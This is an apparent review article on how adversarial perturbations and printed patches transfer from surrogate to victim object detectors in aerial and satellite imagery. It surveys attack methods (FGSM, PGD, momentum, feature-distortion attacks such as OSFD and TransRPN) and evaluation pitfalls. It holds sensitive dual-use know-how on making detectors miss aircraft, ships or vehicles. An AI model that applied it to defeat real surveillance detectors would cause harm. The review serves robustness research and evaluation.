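# Transferability of adversarial perturbations between aerial and satellite object detectors

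## What does it mean for an attack to transfer between overhead detectors?

An overhead object detector is a neural network that finds vehicles, aircraft, ships and other objects in images taken from satellites, aeroplanes or drones. Like other neural networks, it is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are changes made to an image, or to an object in the scene, to cause the network to fail. In the altered image, a person may see cars in an ordinary car park while the detector reports none.

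Designing such a change usually requires access to a detector, and the attacker may not have access to the target detector if it runs on its operator's servers. The attacker can instead build the perturbation on a detector they do have, the surrogate, and use it against the target, the victim. If the victim fails too, the attack has transferred. Experiments are needed to measure how often attacks transfer and how much of their effect remains. Researchers have run most of the relevant experiments on ground-level photographs, so each result should be labelled with the kind of image used.

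### From pixels to boxes

A detector gives each object it finds a box, a class such as "ship" or "small vehicle", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The user picks a threshold and ignores boxes that score below it. Most detectors have two parts. The backbone turns pixels into features, which are grids of numbers describing edges, textures and shapes, and the detection head turns those features into boxes, classes and scores. Developers usually pretrain the backbone on other data.

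Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) is the standard two-stage detector. Its first stage slides a small network across the backbone's feature map. Each position has nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. For each anchor, the network estimates whether the box holds any object (the "objectness" score) and how to shift and stretch the box to fit. A typical map has about 2,400 positions, and so more than 20,000 candidate boxes. A few hundred of them go on to the second stage, which gives each a class and adjusts its box again.

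YOLO, the best-known one-stage detector, skips the proposals. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *You Only Look Once*. The original version divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all, in a single pass. The cell that contains an object's centre is responsible for detecting that object. Each box's confidence score combines the probability that an object is present with the expected overlap between the predicted box and the true one. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Each cell can predict only one class, and the network struggles with groups of small objects, such as cars in a car park or boats in a marina seen from above. Later versions changed the design a good deal but kept the single pass.

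Both detectors tend to put several boxes on one object. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it heavily.

DETR, introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), needs no such step. A convolutional backbone shrinks the image to a feature map with a thirty-second of its height and width, which a transformer then processes. The transformer's central operation, attention, lets every position draw on information from every other. The last part of the transformer starts from a fixed set of learned vectors, the "object queries", and turns each into either one box with a class or the answer "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every true object with exactly one prediction, so the network learns not to predict the same object twice. On COCO, a large collection of ground-level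 photographs, DETR matched Faster R-CNN overall, with better results on large objects and worse ones on small objects. *Deformable DETR* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2020) improved the small-object results by limiting attention to a few sampled points around a reference position.

### Two places for a transformer

The word "transformer" can describe either part of a detector, and the distinction matters for much of the later evidence. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced a backbone. Swin splits the image into squares of 4 by 4 pixels and computes attention only among squares in the same small window. The windows shift in the next layer so that information crosses the old borders, and deeper layers merge neighbouring squares into larger ones. Because attention is limited to windows, computation grows linearly with image size, rather than quadratically as it would with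 attention across the whole image. Swin's feature maps have the same resolutions as those of ResNet, a common convolutional backbone, so Swin can replace ResNet in an existing detector.

A two-stage detector with Swin inside therefore has a transformer backbone and a conventional head. The original DETR has it the other way round. *Transformers in Vision* (2021), a survey, lists both arrangements along with detectors that use transformers throughout. A benchmark on ground-level photographs by Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, happens to include every combination:

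| Detector | Backbone | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | Two-stage |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin (transformer) | Two-stage |
| DETR | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | Transformer |
| DINO | Swin (transformer) | Transformer |

If an attack from a convolutional surrogate hurts DETR but not the Swin version of Mask R-CNN, the backbone is the likelier explanation. The reverse pattern would point to the head. A paper that reports only that its attack "fails on transformers" does not distinguish between these explanations. Family names don't distinguish between them either, because papers classify DETR differently. *FlightScope* (2024), a review of aircraft detection in satellite images, places DETR outside the one-stage and two-stage families, while Winter and colleagues count it as one-stage because it predicts objects directly.

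### The view from above

Much of the research on overhead detection uses the DOTA dataset. *DOTA* (Xia, Bai and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first version, with 2,806 images and 188,282 labelled objects in 15 classes. *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (Ding, Xue and colleagues, 2021) introduced version 2.0, with 11,268 images and almost 1.8 million objects in 18 classes. The images come from Google Earth, two Chinese satellites and aircraft flying over Rotterdam. Ding and colleagues use "aerial" for both satellite and airborne images, so a single DOTA score can mix the two.

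Objects in these images are small. In version 2.0, 77% of them are between 10 and 50 pixels tall, compared with 43% in COCO and 14% in PASCAL VOC, another standard set of ground-level photographs. They are also crowded, with an average of 159 per image compared with about 7 in COCO. Objects seen from above, such as parked cars, can face any direction, whereas gravity keeps people and street signs upright in ground-level photographs. An upright rectangle around a diagonal ship includes a lot of water and often part of the next ship, so many overhead detectors predict tilted boxes instead.

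Some satellite images in DOTA measure about 29,200 by 27,620 pixels, far more than a graphics processor can handle at once. Ding and colleagues cut each scene into tiles 1,024 pixels wide and start a new tile every 824 pixels, so that neighbouring tiles overlap by 200 pixels. They run the detector on each tile, map the resulting boxes back onto the full scene and remove the duplicates. An object in the overlap appears in two tiles, so an attacker has to hide it in both.

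A transfer rate measured on photographs of dogs and buses may not hold for cars 20 pixels long in overhead images, though attacks on overhead detectors are not uniformly harder or easier.

### The perturbation itself

Training a detector means finding weights, written θ, that make a loss function L small. The loss measures how far the detector's output for an image x is from the correct answer y. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image. In the usual formulation, which Winter and colleagues set out, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that does the following:

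maximise L(x + δ, θ, y) over all δ in Δ, where Δ = {δ : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε}

Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The condition on the right limits the change to each pixel value to at most ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget. On the common 0–255 scale, a budget of 8 lets each colour value move up or down by at most 8, which is hard to see.

A detector's loss usually has separate terms for class, box position and objectness, and an attacker can attack any of them. The detector may then miss objects, misclassify them, misplace their boxes or report objects that aren't there. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, then changes the pixel by ε in that direction. Stronger methods such as projected gradient descent (PGD) take many smaller steps and bring the perturbation back inside Δ after each one.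 All of these methods need the network's weights to calculate gradients, so an attacker who doesn't have the target detector's weights uses a surrogate.

An adversarial patch obeys a different limit. Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, a survey and benchmark for overhead imagery, write the altered image x* as

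x* = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p

Here M is a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, p is the pattern, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Inside the mask, the pattern replaces the image and may take any value, so only the patch's size, shape and position restrict the attacker.

The two forms suit different attackers. A faint change spread over the whole image has to be added to the image file, so the attacker needs access to the data. Mei and colleagues point out that a camera would not pick up such a change from the physical world. A patch can be placed on the ground before the image is taken, but it then has to work despite the effects of printing, weather, lighting and the camera's optics. Pasting a patch into image files tests the pattern but not these physical effects.

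Most whole-image attacks compute a new δ for each image. A universal perturbation is one fixed δ meant to work on many.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim detector's architecture and weights. This is the worst case for the defender, and it shows how much damage a given perturbation budget can do. Grey-box attackers know part of the system, perhaps the architecture but not the weights. Black-box attackers know neither, and Mei and colleagues describe two methods such attackers can use. A transfer attack builds the perturbation on a surrogate model without querying the victim. A query attack sends images to the victim and uses its outputs to work out which changes help. This requires access to the running system and leaves a record of unusual requests there.

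Some methods combine the two. EBAD, an attack that makes detectors mislabel objects, starts with surrogates and then refines the perturbation by repeatedly querying one chosen detector for its loss. Only damage to a detector that the attack never used would be evidence of transfer. This distinction is easy to miss because papers use the same terms differently. Winter and colleagues use "victim" for the detector that EBAD queries and "target" for the one they finally test. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), "victim" means the surrogate, the detector on which the attack was built.

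Adversarial training is meant to defend a victim detector by training it on perturbed images. A transfer attack from an ordinary surrogate tests this defence less severely than a defence-aware attack optimised against the hardened model itself.

The surrogate and victim can also differ to varying degrees. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) separates transfer to a victim that works at another resolution, was trained on other data, has another backbone, or uses a different detection algorithm. Some attacks transfer poorly even between implementations of the same algorithm. Winter and colleagues tested an older attack called TOG on two implementations of the YOLOv3 detector, using PASCAL VOC photographs. TOG cut the detection score from 78.7% to 1.9% on the implementation it was built for, but only from 75.8% to 59.5% on the other.

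In another of their tests, even the weights stayed the same. DETR scored 13.2% on photographs altered by an attack called AFOG when they stayed at the size the attack had used, but 66.6% when they were resized to their original dimensions. Overhead systems routinely cut up scenes and often rescale them, so an attack on one could fail for reasons unrelated to the victim's architecture.

### Scoring the damage

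The detection scores just quoted are mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with a true box exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Lowering the confidence threshold lets the detector find more of the true objects (higher recall), but usually a larger share of its boxes are then wrong (lower precision). Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall for one class, and mAP is the mean of AP over all classes. The drop in mAP is the most common measure of an attack's effect.

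A drop in mAP means little without the detector's score before the attack. In the first DOTA experiments, with upright boxes, Xia and colleagues measured an mAP of 60.5% for Faster R-CNN, 39.2% for YOLOv2 and 29.9% for SSD, another one-stage detector. An attack that lowered each score by 25 points would leave SSD with 4.9% and Faster R-CNN with 35.5%, more than half its original score. On small vehicles, SSD scored only 0.05% without any attack, so an attack could hardly lower its score.

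Some papers instead report remaining confidence, the score the detector still gives an object after the attack. This captures partial effects, since a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 may leave the object above the user's threshold and mAP almost unchanged. But detectors define confidence differently. The original YOLO includes expected box overlap in its score, while DETR's score is only a class probability, so a lower average confidence on one detector than on another does not show that the attack worked better there.

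Attack success rate is the least standard of the three because the definition of success varies between papers, so two papers can both report 80% and mean quite different things. Winter and colleagues give several examples, including EBAD and ASC. For EBAD, the rate is the share of images in which the chosen object receives the attacker's label with an IoU above 0.3. For ASC, an attack that makes objects disappear, a detection survives if its IoU is above 0.5 and its confidence is above a threshold that varies by detector.

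The choice of measure changes how serious an attack looks, even on the same images. When Winter and colleagues ran EBAD against YOLOv3, which the attack had used to craft its perturbations, mAP fell by 74.5% of its clean value. The share of objects that the detector both found and labelled correctly fell by 51.0%, and a version of AP that ignores class labels fell by only 19.5%. The detector still found most of the objects but mislabelled many of them. These errors matter much more to someone counting aircraft by type than to someone checking whether an airfield is empty.

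Perturbation budgets also vary. In EBAD, ε caps the total change to a pixel. CAA, an attack that exploits which objects tend to appear together, uses ε to limit each step of the optimisation. OSFD, which distorts the surrogate's internal features, produced changes as large as 7 when Winter and colleagues set its ε to 5. Datasets, IoU thresholds and detector implementations differ too, so a ranking of attacks assembled from separate papers has very little value. Comparisons are much safer within one study, where the same people ran every attack under the same conditions.

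### A worked example

Suppose two overhead detectors each reach an AP of 0.70 on clean images of vehicles. An attacker optimises a patch on one of them, the surrogate, and pastes it onto every vehicle in the test set. The surrogate's AP falls to 0.10. On the victim, the same patched images give an AP of 0.45. The experimenter also pastes on a patch of random colours, with the same size and position, and finds that both detectors fall to 0.62. (All these numbers are invented.)

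| Condition | AP | Loss from clean |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.70 | – |
| Random patch, either detector | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Optimised patch, victim (transfer) | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Optimised patch, surrogate (white-box) | 0.10 | 0.60 |

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu, 2024) defines the transfer rate as the victim's loss of AP divided by the surrogate's. Here the victim lost 0.25 AP and the surrogate 0.60, so the transfer rate is 0.25/0.60, or 42%.

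The formula works well here because both detectors start from the same score, but it can mislead when they don't. In one test on KITTI, a set of ground-level driving images, Nazeri and colleagues used FGSM to attack a version of DETR, the surrogate, and then passed the altered images to Faster R-CNN. They report a transfer rate of 105.9%. The surrogate's AP fell by half, from 0.352 to 0.176. Faster R-CNN started at 0.553, and the transfer rate implies that it ended at about 0.37, a loss of a third. A transfer rate can therefore exceed 100% even when the victim loses a smaller share of its AP than the surrogate, so papers should report each detector's clean score alongside any transfer rate.

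The random patch corrects for occlusion, since a patch covers part of a small vehicle and makes it harder to detect whatever the pattern. In the example, occlusion accounts for 0.08 of the loss on both detectors. Measured from 0.62 instead of 0.70, the loss from the optimised pattern is 0.17 on the victim and 0.52 on the surrogate, so the transfer rate falls from 42% to 0.17/0.52, or 33%. If the random patch alone had lowered the victim's score to 0.46, almost none of the victim's loss would have come from the attacker's optimisation, but the uncorrected rate would still have been 42%. For a perturbation spread across the whole image, the matching control is random noise with the same budget. Nazeri and colleagues report no such control, so their rates don't separate the effect of the optimised pattern from the effect of disturbing the image at all.

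Showing that an attack transfers therefore requires a clean baseline for each detector, a white-box baseline that measures the perturbation's effect on the detector it was built on, and a random-pattern control. Without the white-box baseline, a failed transfer could mean either that the victim detector is robust to the attack or that the attack never worked on any detector.

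## Why does a perturbation built on one detector affect another?

A perturbation built on one detector often worsens the detections of another, even though the two were trained separately and have different weights. The general explanation is that their losses respond to pixel changes in similar ways. Researchers trace that similarity to shared backbones and pretraining, similar training data, and reliance on the same fragile patterns in images. Several of the best-controlled experiments use classifiers, which give a whole image one label without locating objects.

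### The gradient argument

The gradient of a detector's loss with respect to an image has one number for every colour value in the image. Each number measures how quickly the loss rises as that value increases. Let g be the victim's gradient on a clean image x, and ĝ the surrogate's. For a small perturbation δ, the victim's loss is roughly

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · g

The dot stands for the inner product: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. The attacker doesn't know g, so they step along ĝ instead. If the step has overall length ε, then δ = εĝ/‖ĝ‖, and the victim's loss changes by about

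ε (ĝ · g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The loss rises whenever the inner product ĝ · g is positive. A white-box attacker could step along g itself and raise the loss by ε‖g‖, so cos θ is the share of the white-box effect that transfers. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this result.

Most attacks on detectors limit the change to each pixel value instead of the perturbation's overall length. The best step on the surrogate is then the FGSM step, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and a positive inner product between the two gradients no longer guarantees success. Take an image with three pixel values, a surrogate gradient of (10, −1, −1) and a victim gradient of (1, 1, 1). The inner product is 8. The attacker raises the first value by ε and lowers the other two by ε, which changes the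 victim's loss by ε(1 − 1 − 1) = −ε, a slight decrease. With millions of pixel values such reversals are less likely, but for the attack to transfer, the two gradients need to agree in sign across many pixels, not just on a few large entries.

The formula also explains why random noise does so little. An 800 by 800 colour image has 1.92 million values, and in that many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any given gradient, with a typical cosine of about 0.0007. A surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of only 0.05 with the victim's does about 70 times better. *TransRPN* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2021) compared random noise with optimised perturbations on COCO photographs, using a budget of 15 on the 0–255 scale for both. The noise lowered the mAP of nine detectors by at most 0.03, while the optimised perturbations lowered the mAP of some of them almost to zero.

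The formula includes the size of the victim's gradient, ‖g‖, as well as alignment, so a victim with a steep loss is easier to damage with perturbations from any surrogate. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the stability of the surrogate. If the surrogate's loss surface changes a lot when it is retrained on a fresh sample of the same data, an attack may find a peak that exists only in that one copy. Their experiments supported all three factors, but with small models that classified handwritten digits, faces and Android apps.

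*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) compares gradients directly on larger image classifiers. The closer a surrogate's gradients were to the victim's, the lower the victim's accuracy after the attack. But as the surrogates trained past their best point, transfer fell while gradient alignment in many cases hardly changed, so alignment can't fully explain transfer. *Evolving Architectures with Gradient Misalignment toward Low Adversarial Transferability* (2021) builds on an earlier defence that reduced alignment deliberately. Researchers trained a second network, with the same architecture as the first, so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the first's, and fewer attacks then transferred between the two.

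### Shared backbones and pretraining

If aligned gradients cause transfer, the backbone is the obvious candidate for what aligns them, since every gradient that reaches the pixels passes through it. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, ran an experiment that separates the effect of the backbone from that of the head. They used 1,000 driving photographs and 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 16. Perturbations built on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone cut that detector's own mAP from 30.2 to 0.18. The other target detectors included versions of RetinaNet, a one-stage detector.

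| Victim | Backbone | Clean mAP | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 30.3 | 7.5 |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-101 | 29.2 | 7.7 |
| RetinaNet | PVT (transformer) | 29.8 | 12.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | Swin-T (transformer) | 31.8 | 17.0 |

RetinaNet with the surrogate's backbone but a different head lost 92% of its mAP. Faster R-CNN with the surrogate's head but a Swin backbone lost 47%. The loss with a ResNet-101 backbone, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, was between these two.

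Li and colleagues' results on COCO fit this pattern less well. They built perturbations on the region proposal network of a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50. These lowered the score of a Faster R-CNN with VGG16, an older convolutional backbone, from 0.47 to 0.06, but lowered the score of SSD with ResNet-50 only from 0.42 to 0.31. The score fell far more for the victim with the same detector type than for the victim with the same backbone. One possible reason is that backbones with the same name have the same layers but can have different weights after training in different detectors.

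An attack can also transfer between detectors with different backbones. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) tested PASCAL VOC photographs altered to defeat YOLOv8x on other detectors, none of which shares its backbone. The success rate was 80.44% against Faster R-CNN, 84.37% against RetinaNet and 73.61% against a Swin detector. An older attack, DAG, had a success rate of 16.23% on the same task, so the choice of attack mattered at least as much as the choice of surrogate.

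Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, studied shared weights rather than shared architecture. They fine-tuned 352 image classifiers from 21 families of public pretrained backbones, using four datasets and four fine-tuning methods, then attacked them using only the original public backbone. Their "backbone attack" ignores labels and final outputs, and changes the image until its features point in a different direction from the clean image's features. It outperformed a strong query attack and often came close to a white-box attack, so fine-tuning evidently preserved much of the backbone's original sensitivity. If an operator fine-tunes a public backbone for aircraft detection, that backbone may therefore be a good surrogate for an attacker, though detector training also involves boxes and proposals, which these classifiers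 lacked.

### Training data and fragile features

Backbones, pretraining and training data usually vary together, which makes it hard to tell how much each affects transfer. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, varied them separately. Deepfake detectors are image classifiers that label a picture of a face as real or manipulated. They don't draw boxes, and their images are very different from satellite images. The researchers trained 60 of them, one for every combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining (on everyday photographs or on face recognition) and five sets of training data. This gave 3,540 ordered pairs of a surrogate and a different victim for each attack.

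They used two attacks, AutoAttack and CW-EOT, with a budget of 8. AutoAttack combines several standard methods. CW-EOT optimises the perturbation over small random rotations, shifts, rescalings and noise to push the surrogate's output past its threshold by a margin. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on the surrogates. The table shows how many percentage points attack success rises when the surrogate and victim share one property, with the others held fixed.

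| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

Every property helped under both attacks, but a shared backbone mattered most for AutoAttack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered most for CW-EOT. The choice of surrogate should therefore depend on the attack, and a study that uses only one attack can easily attribute transfer to the wrong cause. Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

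Average transfer was low, at 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW-EOT. The researchers also calculated the success rate for an attacker who could pick the best perturbation for each image from a pool of surrogates. It reached 64.48% even when no surrogate had the victim's backbone or its complete training set. An attacker would need feedback from the victim to make those picks, so this is an upper limit for that pool. Still, the result shows that averaging over badly chosen surrogates can make a victim look safer than it is.

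One hypothesis for why training data matters even when architectures differ is that datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but break under tiny changes. Detectors trained on similar satellite images might, for instance, all rely on a faint texture around parked aircraft that a person would never notice. A perturbation that erased the texture would then affect all of them. Mamede and colleagues suggest that shared data may lead different architectures to such cues, but they did not measure features or gradients, and their transfer rates would look the same if shared data aligned the models for some other reason. A test in overhead images would add or remove a known fragile pattern in the training data and measure whether transfer rises or falls with it. The hypothesis is plausible, but so far it has much less direct support than the backbone explanation.

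### What works against transfer

Transfer can fail in more ways between detectors than between classifiers. Detectors that use anchors, grid cells or object queries match predictions to objects differently, and the matching determines which predictions enter the loss and therefore the gradient's direction. An attack that maximises Faster R-CNN's loss acts most strongly on the boxes that Faster R-CNN has matched to objects, but another detector may have no boxes of the same size at those positions.

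Non-maximum suppression, which removes duplicate boxes, can also make a transferred attack fail. If the perturbation pushes only the most confident of a dozen overlapping boxes on a ship below the detection threshold, non-maximum suppression keeps the next most confident box, and the victim still detects the ship. To hide the ship, the attacker has to push every good candidate below the threshold, including candidates that only the victim produces.

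Li and colleagues found that an attack on final outputs can transfer poorly. One version of their attack lowered only the objectness scores from the proposal network with ResNet-50. The matching Faster R-CNN fell from 0.58 to 0.05. YOLOv3 fell only from 0.40 to 0.38, the same drop that random noise caused, so nothing specific to the attack had transferred.

This is overfitting, much like a model memorising its training set, and more optimisation can make it worse. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) tracks the gradients of surrogate and victim networks during multi-step attacks. After the first few steps, the two gradients point in increasingly different directions. The first-order argument describes a single small step from the clean image, whereas a strong attack may take 200 steps, each from a point reached using only the surrogate.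 Methods for improving transfer mostly try to stop the perturbation from fitting features specific to the surrogate.

### Momentum and altered inputs

With momentum, the attacker adds each new gradient to a decaying sum of the earlier ones and steps along the total. Directions that recur build up, while those that reverse from one step to the next cancel out. The attacker hopes that the recurring directions are the ones the victim detector shares.

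Input transformations apply the same idea to the image. The attacker randomly resizes, shifts or rotates the image before computing each gradient, so the perturbation can't depend on the exact position of every pixel. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, tested random resizing with padding on ImageNet classifiers. For attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50, it raised average success across four victims from 44.0% to 58.6%. They propose that resizing slightly biases every gradient but also averages out noise, which is plentiful in ordinary networks. On an adversarially trained surrogate, whose gradients are already steady, the same resizing lowered success from 76.0% to 65.7%. Jiang and Chen treat this explanation as tentative because the measured gain in alignment was tiny.

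*Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests transfer on overhead images, though again with classifiers, which name the type of ship or aircraft in a cropped Google Earth image. For ships, attacks built on DenseNet-121 were used against VGG-16. Plain PGD succeeded 21.23% of the time, an attack with random resizing 46.79%, and a momentum attack 57.86%, although PGD and momentum both fooled DenseNet-121 every time. For aircraft, random resizing did better than momentum, at 48.0% compared with 26.9%. A transformation that helps on one kind of overhead target may therefore not be the best choice for another.

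Liu and colleagues' method, local mixing, first rotates, rescales or crops the image. It then blends a random rectangle with the same region of another image, which varies the background but keeps most of the object intact. The attacker averages the gradient over 25 such mixtures at each step. The method also lowers the correct class's raw score (its logit) directly, instead of using the usual cross-entropy loss. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to that logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability given to the correct class, so it is close to zero when the classifier is almost certain. A further term favours smooth perturbations over fine-grained noise, which different networks tend to process differently.

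With ResNet surrogates on aircraft, local mixing raised black-box success by an average of 17.28 percentage points over the best earlier attack. Across all six surrogates, the average gain was 12.15 points on aircraft and 8.84 on ships. The rival figures for aircraft came from an earlier paper, whereas Liu and colleagues reran the rival attacks on ships. All the networks were trained on the same images, which probably helped every attack. The task is also easier to attack than detection because the images are already cropped around the object, so an attack doesn't have to deal with anchors or suppress spare boxes.

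Gradient similarity alone can't explain their results. Perturbations built on VGG-16 fooled Inception-ResNet-v2, a much more elaborate network, 52.59% of the time on aircraft, but the rate in the other direction was 11.64%. The cosine between two gradients on a clean image is the same whichever network is the surrogate, so something else must cause the gap, such as the steepness of the victim's loss or the path the attack takes on each surrogate. Knowing only that two models are similar is therefore not enough to predict how well an attack will transfer from one to the other.

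### Several surrogates at once

An attacker can also build one perturbation using several detectors. Adding up the detectors' losses favours changes that work against all of them, and such changes should depend less on the peculiarities of any one detector. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this method for adversarial patches in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, adjusting the weight on each detector's loss during training so that no single detector dominated. They optimised the patches on photographs of people and tested them by pasting them digitally into COCO images.

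One study's main patch used YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates, so SSD was the only detector tested that the patch was not built on. With this patch, SSD's mAP was 32.08%, compared with 56.19% with a patch of random noise and 52.07% with a plain white one. Another group's patch, built on YOLOv5 alone, left SSD at 37.47%. The second surrogate seems to have helped modestly, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

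Other combinations were less encouraging. A patch built on YOLOv5 and SSD left the unseen Faster R-CNN at 33.87%, no better than the 33.57% from the patch built on YOLOv5 alone. Surprisingly, a patch built on Faster R-CNN and SSD reduced YOLOv5 to 28.15%, while the patch built on YOLOv5 itself and SSD reduced it only to 33.09%. The choice of surrogates seems to matter at least as much as having more than one, and an attacker can't determine which to pick from a few single runs.

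### Attacks on features

Since heads differ so much, an attacker can leave the head's outputs out of the loss and damage the features it receives. TransRPN does this to the region proposal network of Faster R-CNN. Li and colleagues chose that network because it resembles YOLO and SSD: all of them score and adjust many candidate boxes in one pass. Their loss is the average cosine similarity between clean features fᵢ and perturbed features fᵢ′ at three layers:

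L = (1/3) Σᵢ (fᵢ · fᵢ′)/(‖fᵢ‖ ‖fᵢ′‖)

The attacker minimizes L within the budget, using up to 20 steps with momentum. TransRPN is better understood as an attack on a backbone trained for detection, because the three layers are inside the backbone and the loss does not use proposals, despite the method's name.

Changing the loss made a large difference. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, YOLOv3 fell to 0.17 under the feature loss, compared with 0.38 when Li and colleagues attacked objectness. A VGG16 surrogate worked even better, with YOLOv3 falling from 0.40 to 0.05 and a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-152 from 0.63 to 0.04. Li and colleagues suspect that simpler networks make better surrogates. This agrees with what Demontis and colleagues found for small models, but it is based on only one VGG network and three ResNets.

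OSFD, presented at the AAAI conference in 2024 by Ding, Chen and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, goes further in exploiting how detectors represent objects. A detector's backbone responds strongly where there is an object and weakly elsewhere. OSFD tries to weaken the response on the object and strengthen it just outside. The attacker maximises

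L = Σᵢ (1/Nᵢ) Σⱼ (Fᵢⱼ(T(x̃)) − k Fᵢⱼ(x))²

Here x is the clean image and x̃ the perturbed one. Fᵢⱼ is the j-th of the Nᵢ feature values at stage i of the backbone, T is a random transformation, and k is 3.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of k. Suppose a feature on the object has the value 10 in the clean image, and the reference value is therefore 30. The perturbed feature also starts near 10, so lowering it moves it further from 30. At a spot beside the object, the clean value is 0.1 and the reference is 0.3. If T rotates the image slightly, part of the object's strong response lands on this spot and gives it a value of 2. This is already above the reference, so the value has to rise to move further away. The victim's head then receives a weakened response on the object and false signals around it.

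Ding and colleagues tested OSFD on 2,000 PASCAL VOC photographs with a nominal perturbation budget of 5 and 200 steps. They used eight detectors, whose clean mAP ranged from 0.521 to 0.717. Four of these served as surrogates, and each surrogate's perturbations were tested on the other seven detectors. The table gives the victims' average mAP under OSFD and under TOG, which attacks the detector's training loss.

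| Surrogate | Backbone | Victims under TOG | Victims under OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 0.373 | 0.118 |
| VFNet | ResNet-50 | 0.215 | 0.042 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 0.130 | 0.039 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin | 0.123 | 0.054 |

With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, DETR's score fell from 0.623 to 0.004. DETR's transformer head works quite differently from the surrogate's head, but its ResNet-50 backbone is closely related to the surrogate's backbone. The three other victims with ResNet-50 fell to 0.001. Victims with unrelated backbones scored higher: 0.049 for YOLOv3, 0.077 for Mask R-CNN with Swin, and 0.144 for YOLOX. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on driving images.

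Attacking features doesn't always improve transfer, however. NRDM, an older feature attack, is equivalent to OSFD with k set to 1. It transferred better than TOG from YOLOv3 and VFNet, equally well from Mask R-CNN, and slightly worse from Faster R-CNN. Raising k to 3 accounted for most of the improvement there, cutting the victims' average from 0.147 to 0.058 with the same random resizing in both attacks. Ding and colleagues' set of rotations, resizing and blur lowered it to 0.039. When they removed all transformations, the average rose to 0.195, a weaker result than TOG's.

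Li and colleagues had found, by contrast, that random resizing made TransRPN weaker. With the VGG16 surrogate, it left YOLOv3 at 0.11 instead of 0.05. But it also weakened the attack on the matching Faster R-CNN, which suggests that 20 steps were too few for the harder optimisation. OSFD used ten times as many steps, and its loss depends on the transformations to locate the area around the object.

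All eight detectors in the OSFD experiments were trained on COCO, so every victim shared its training data with the surrogate. An attacker targeting a detector trained on private satellite images would not have that advantage. Small objects may also make transfer harder. OSFD depends on distinguishing an object's features from those of its surroundings, but a car 20 pixels long takes up less than one cell in a feature map with 1/32 of the image's height and width.

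## How far do attacks carry among convolutional detectors?

The 2023 benchmark by Mei and colleagues uses every detector as both a surrogate and a victim, with the same target aircraft throughout. Of its 20 detectors, 19 have convolutional backbones and one has a Swin transformer backbone. The convolutional detectors give 342 pairs of a surrogate and a different victim for each attack. The newest YOLO models in the benchmark are the five sizes of YOLOv5, first released in 2020, so it leaves out every later version.

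### Eighteen model aircraft

Mei and colleagues trained all the detectors on DOTA, so every surrogate shared its training data with its victims, as in the OSFD experiments. They optimised the patches on aircraft from RSOD, another set of overhead images, then printed the patches and photographed them with 1:400 scale model aircraft.

The score is the detector's average confidence over 18 aircraft. Without a patch, it ranges from 0.710 for ATSS to 0.999 for Cascade R-CNN. A detection below 0.2 counts as a miss. Misses apparently enter the average as zeros, because many averages are far below 0.2. An average of 0.014, for example, means the detector found one of the 18 aircraft, with a confidence of about 0.25.

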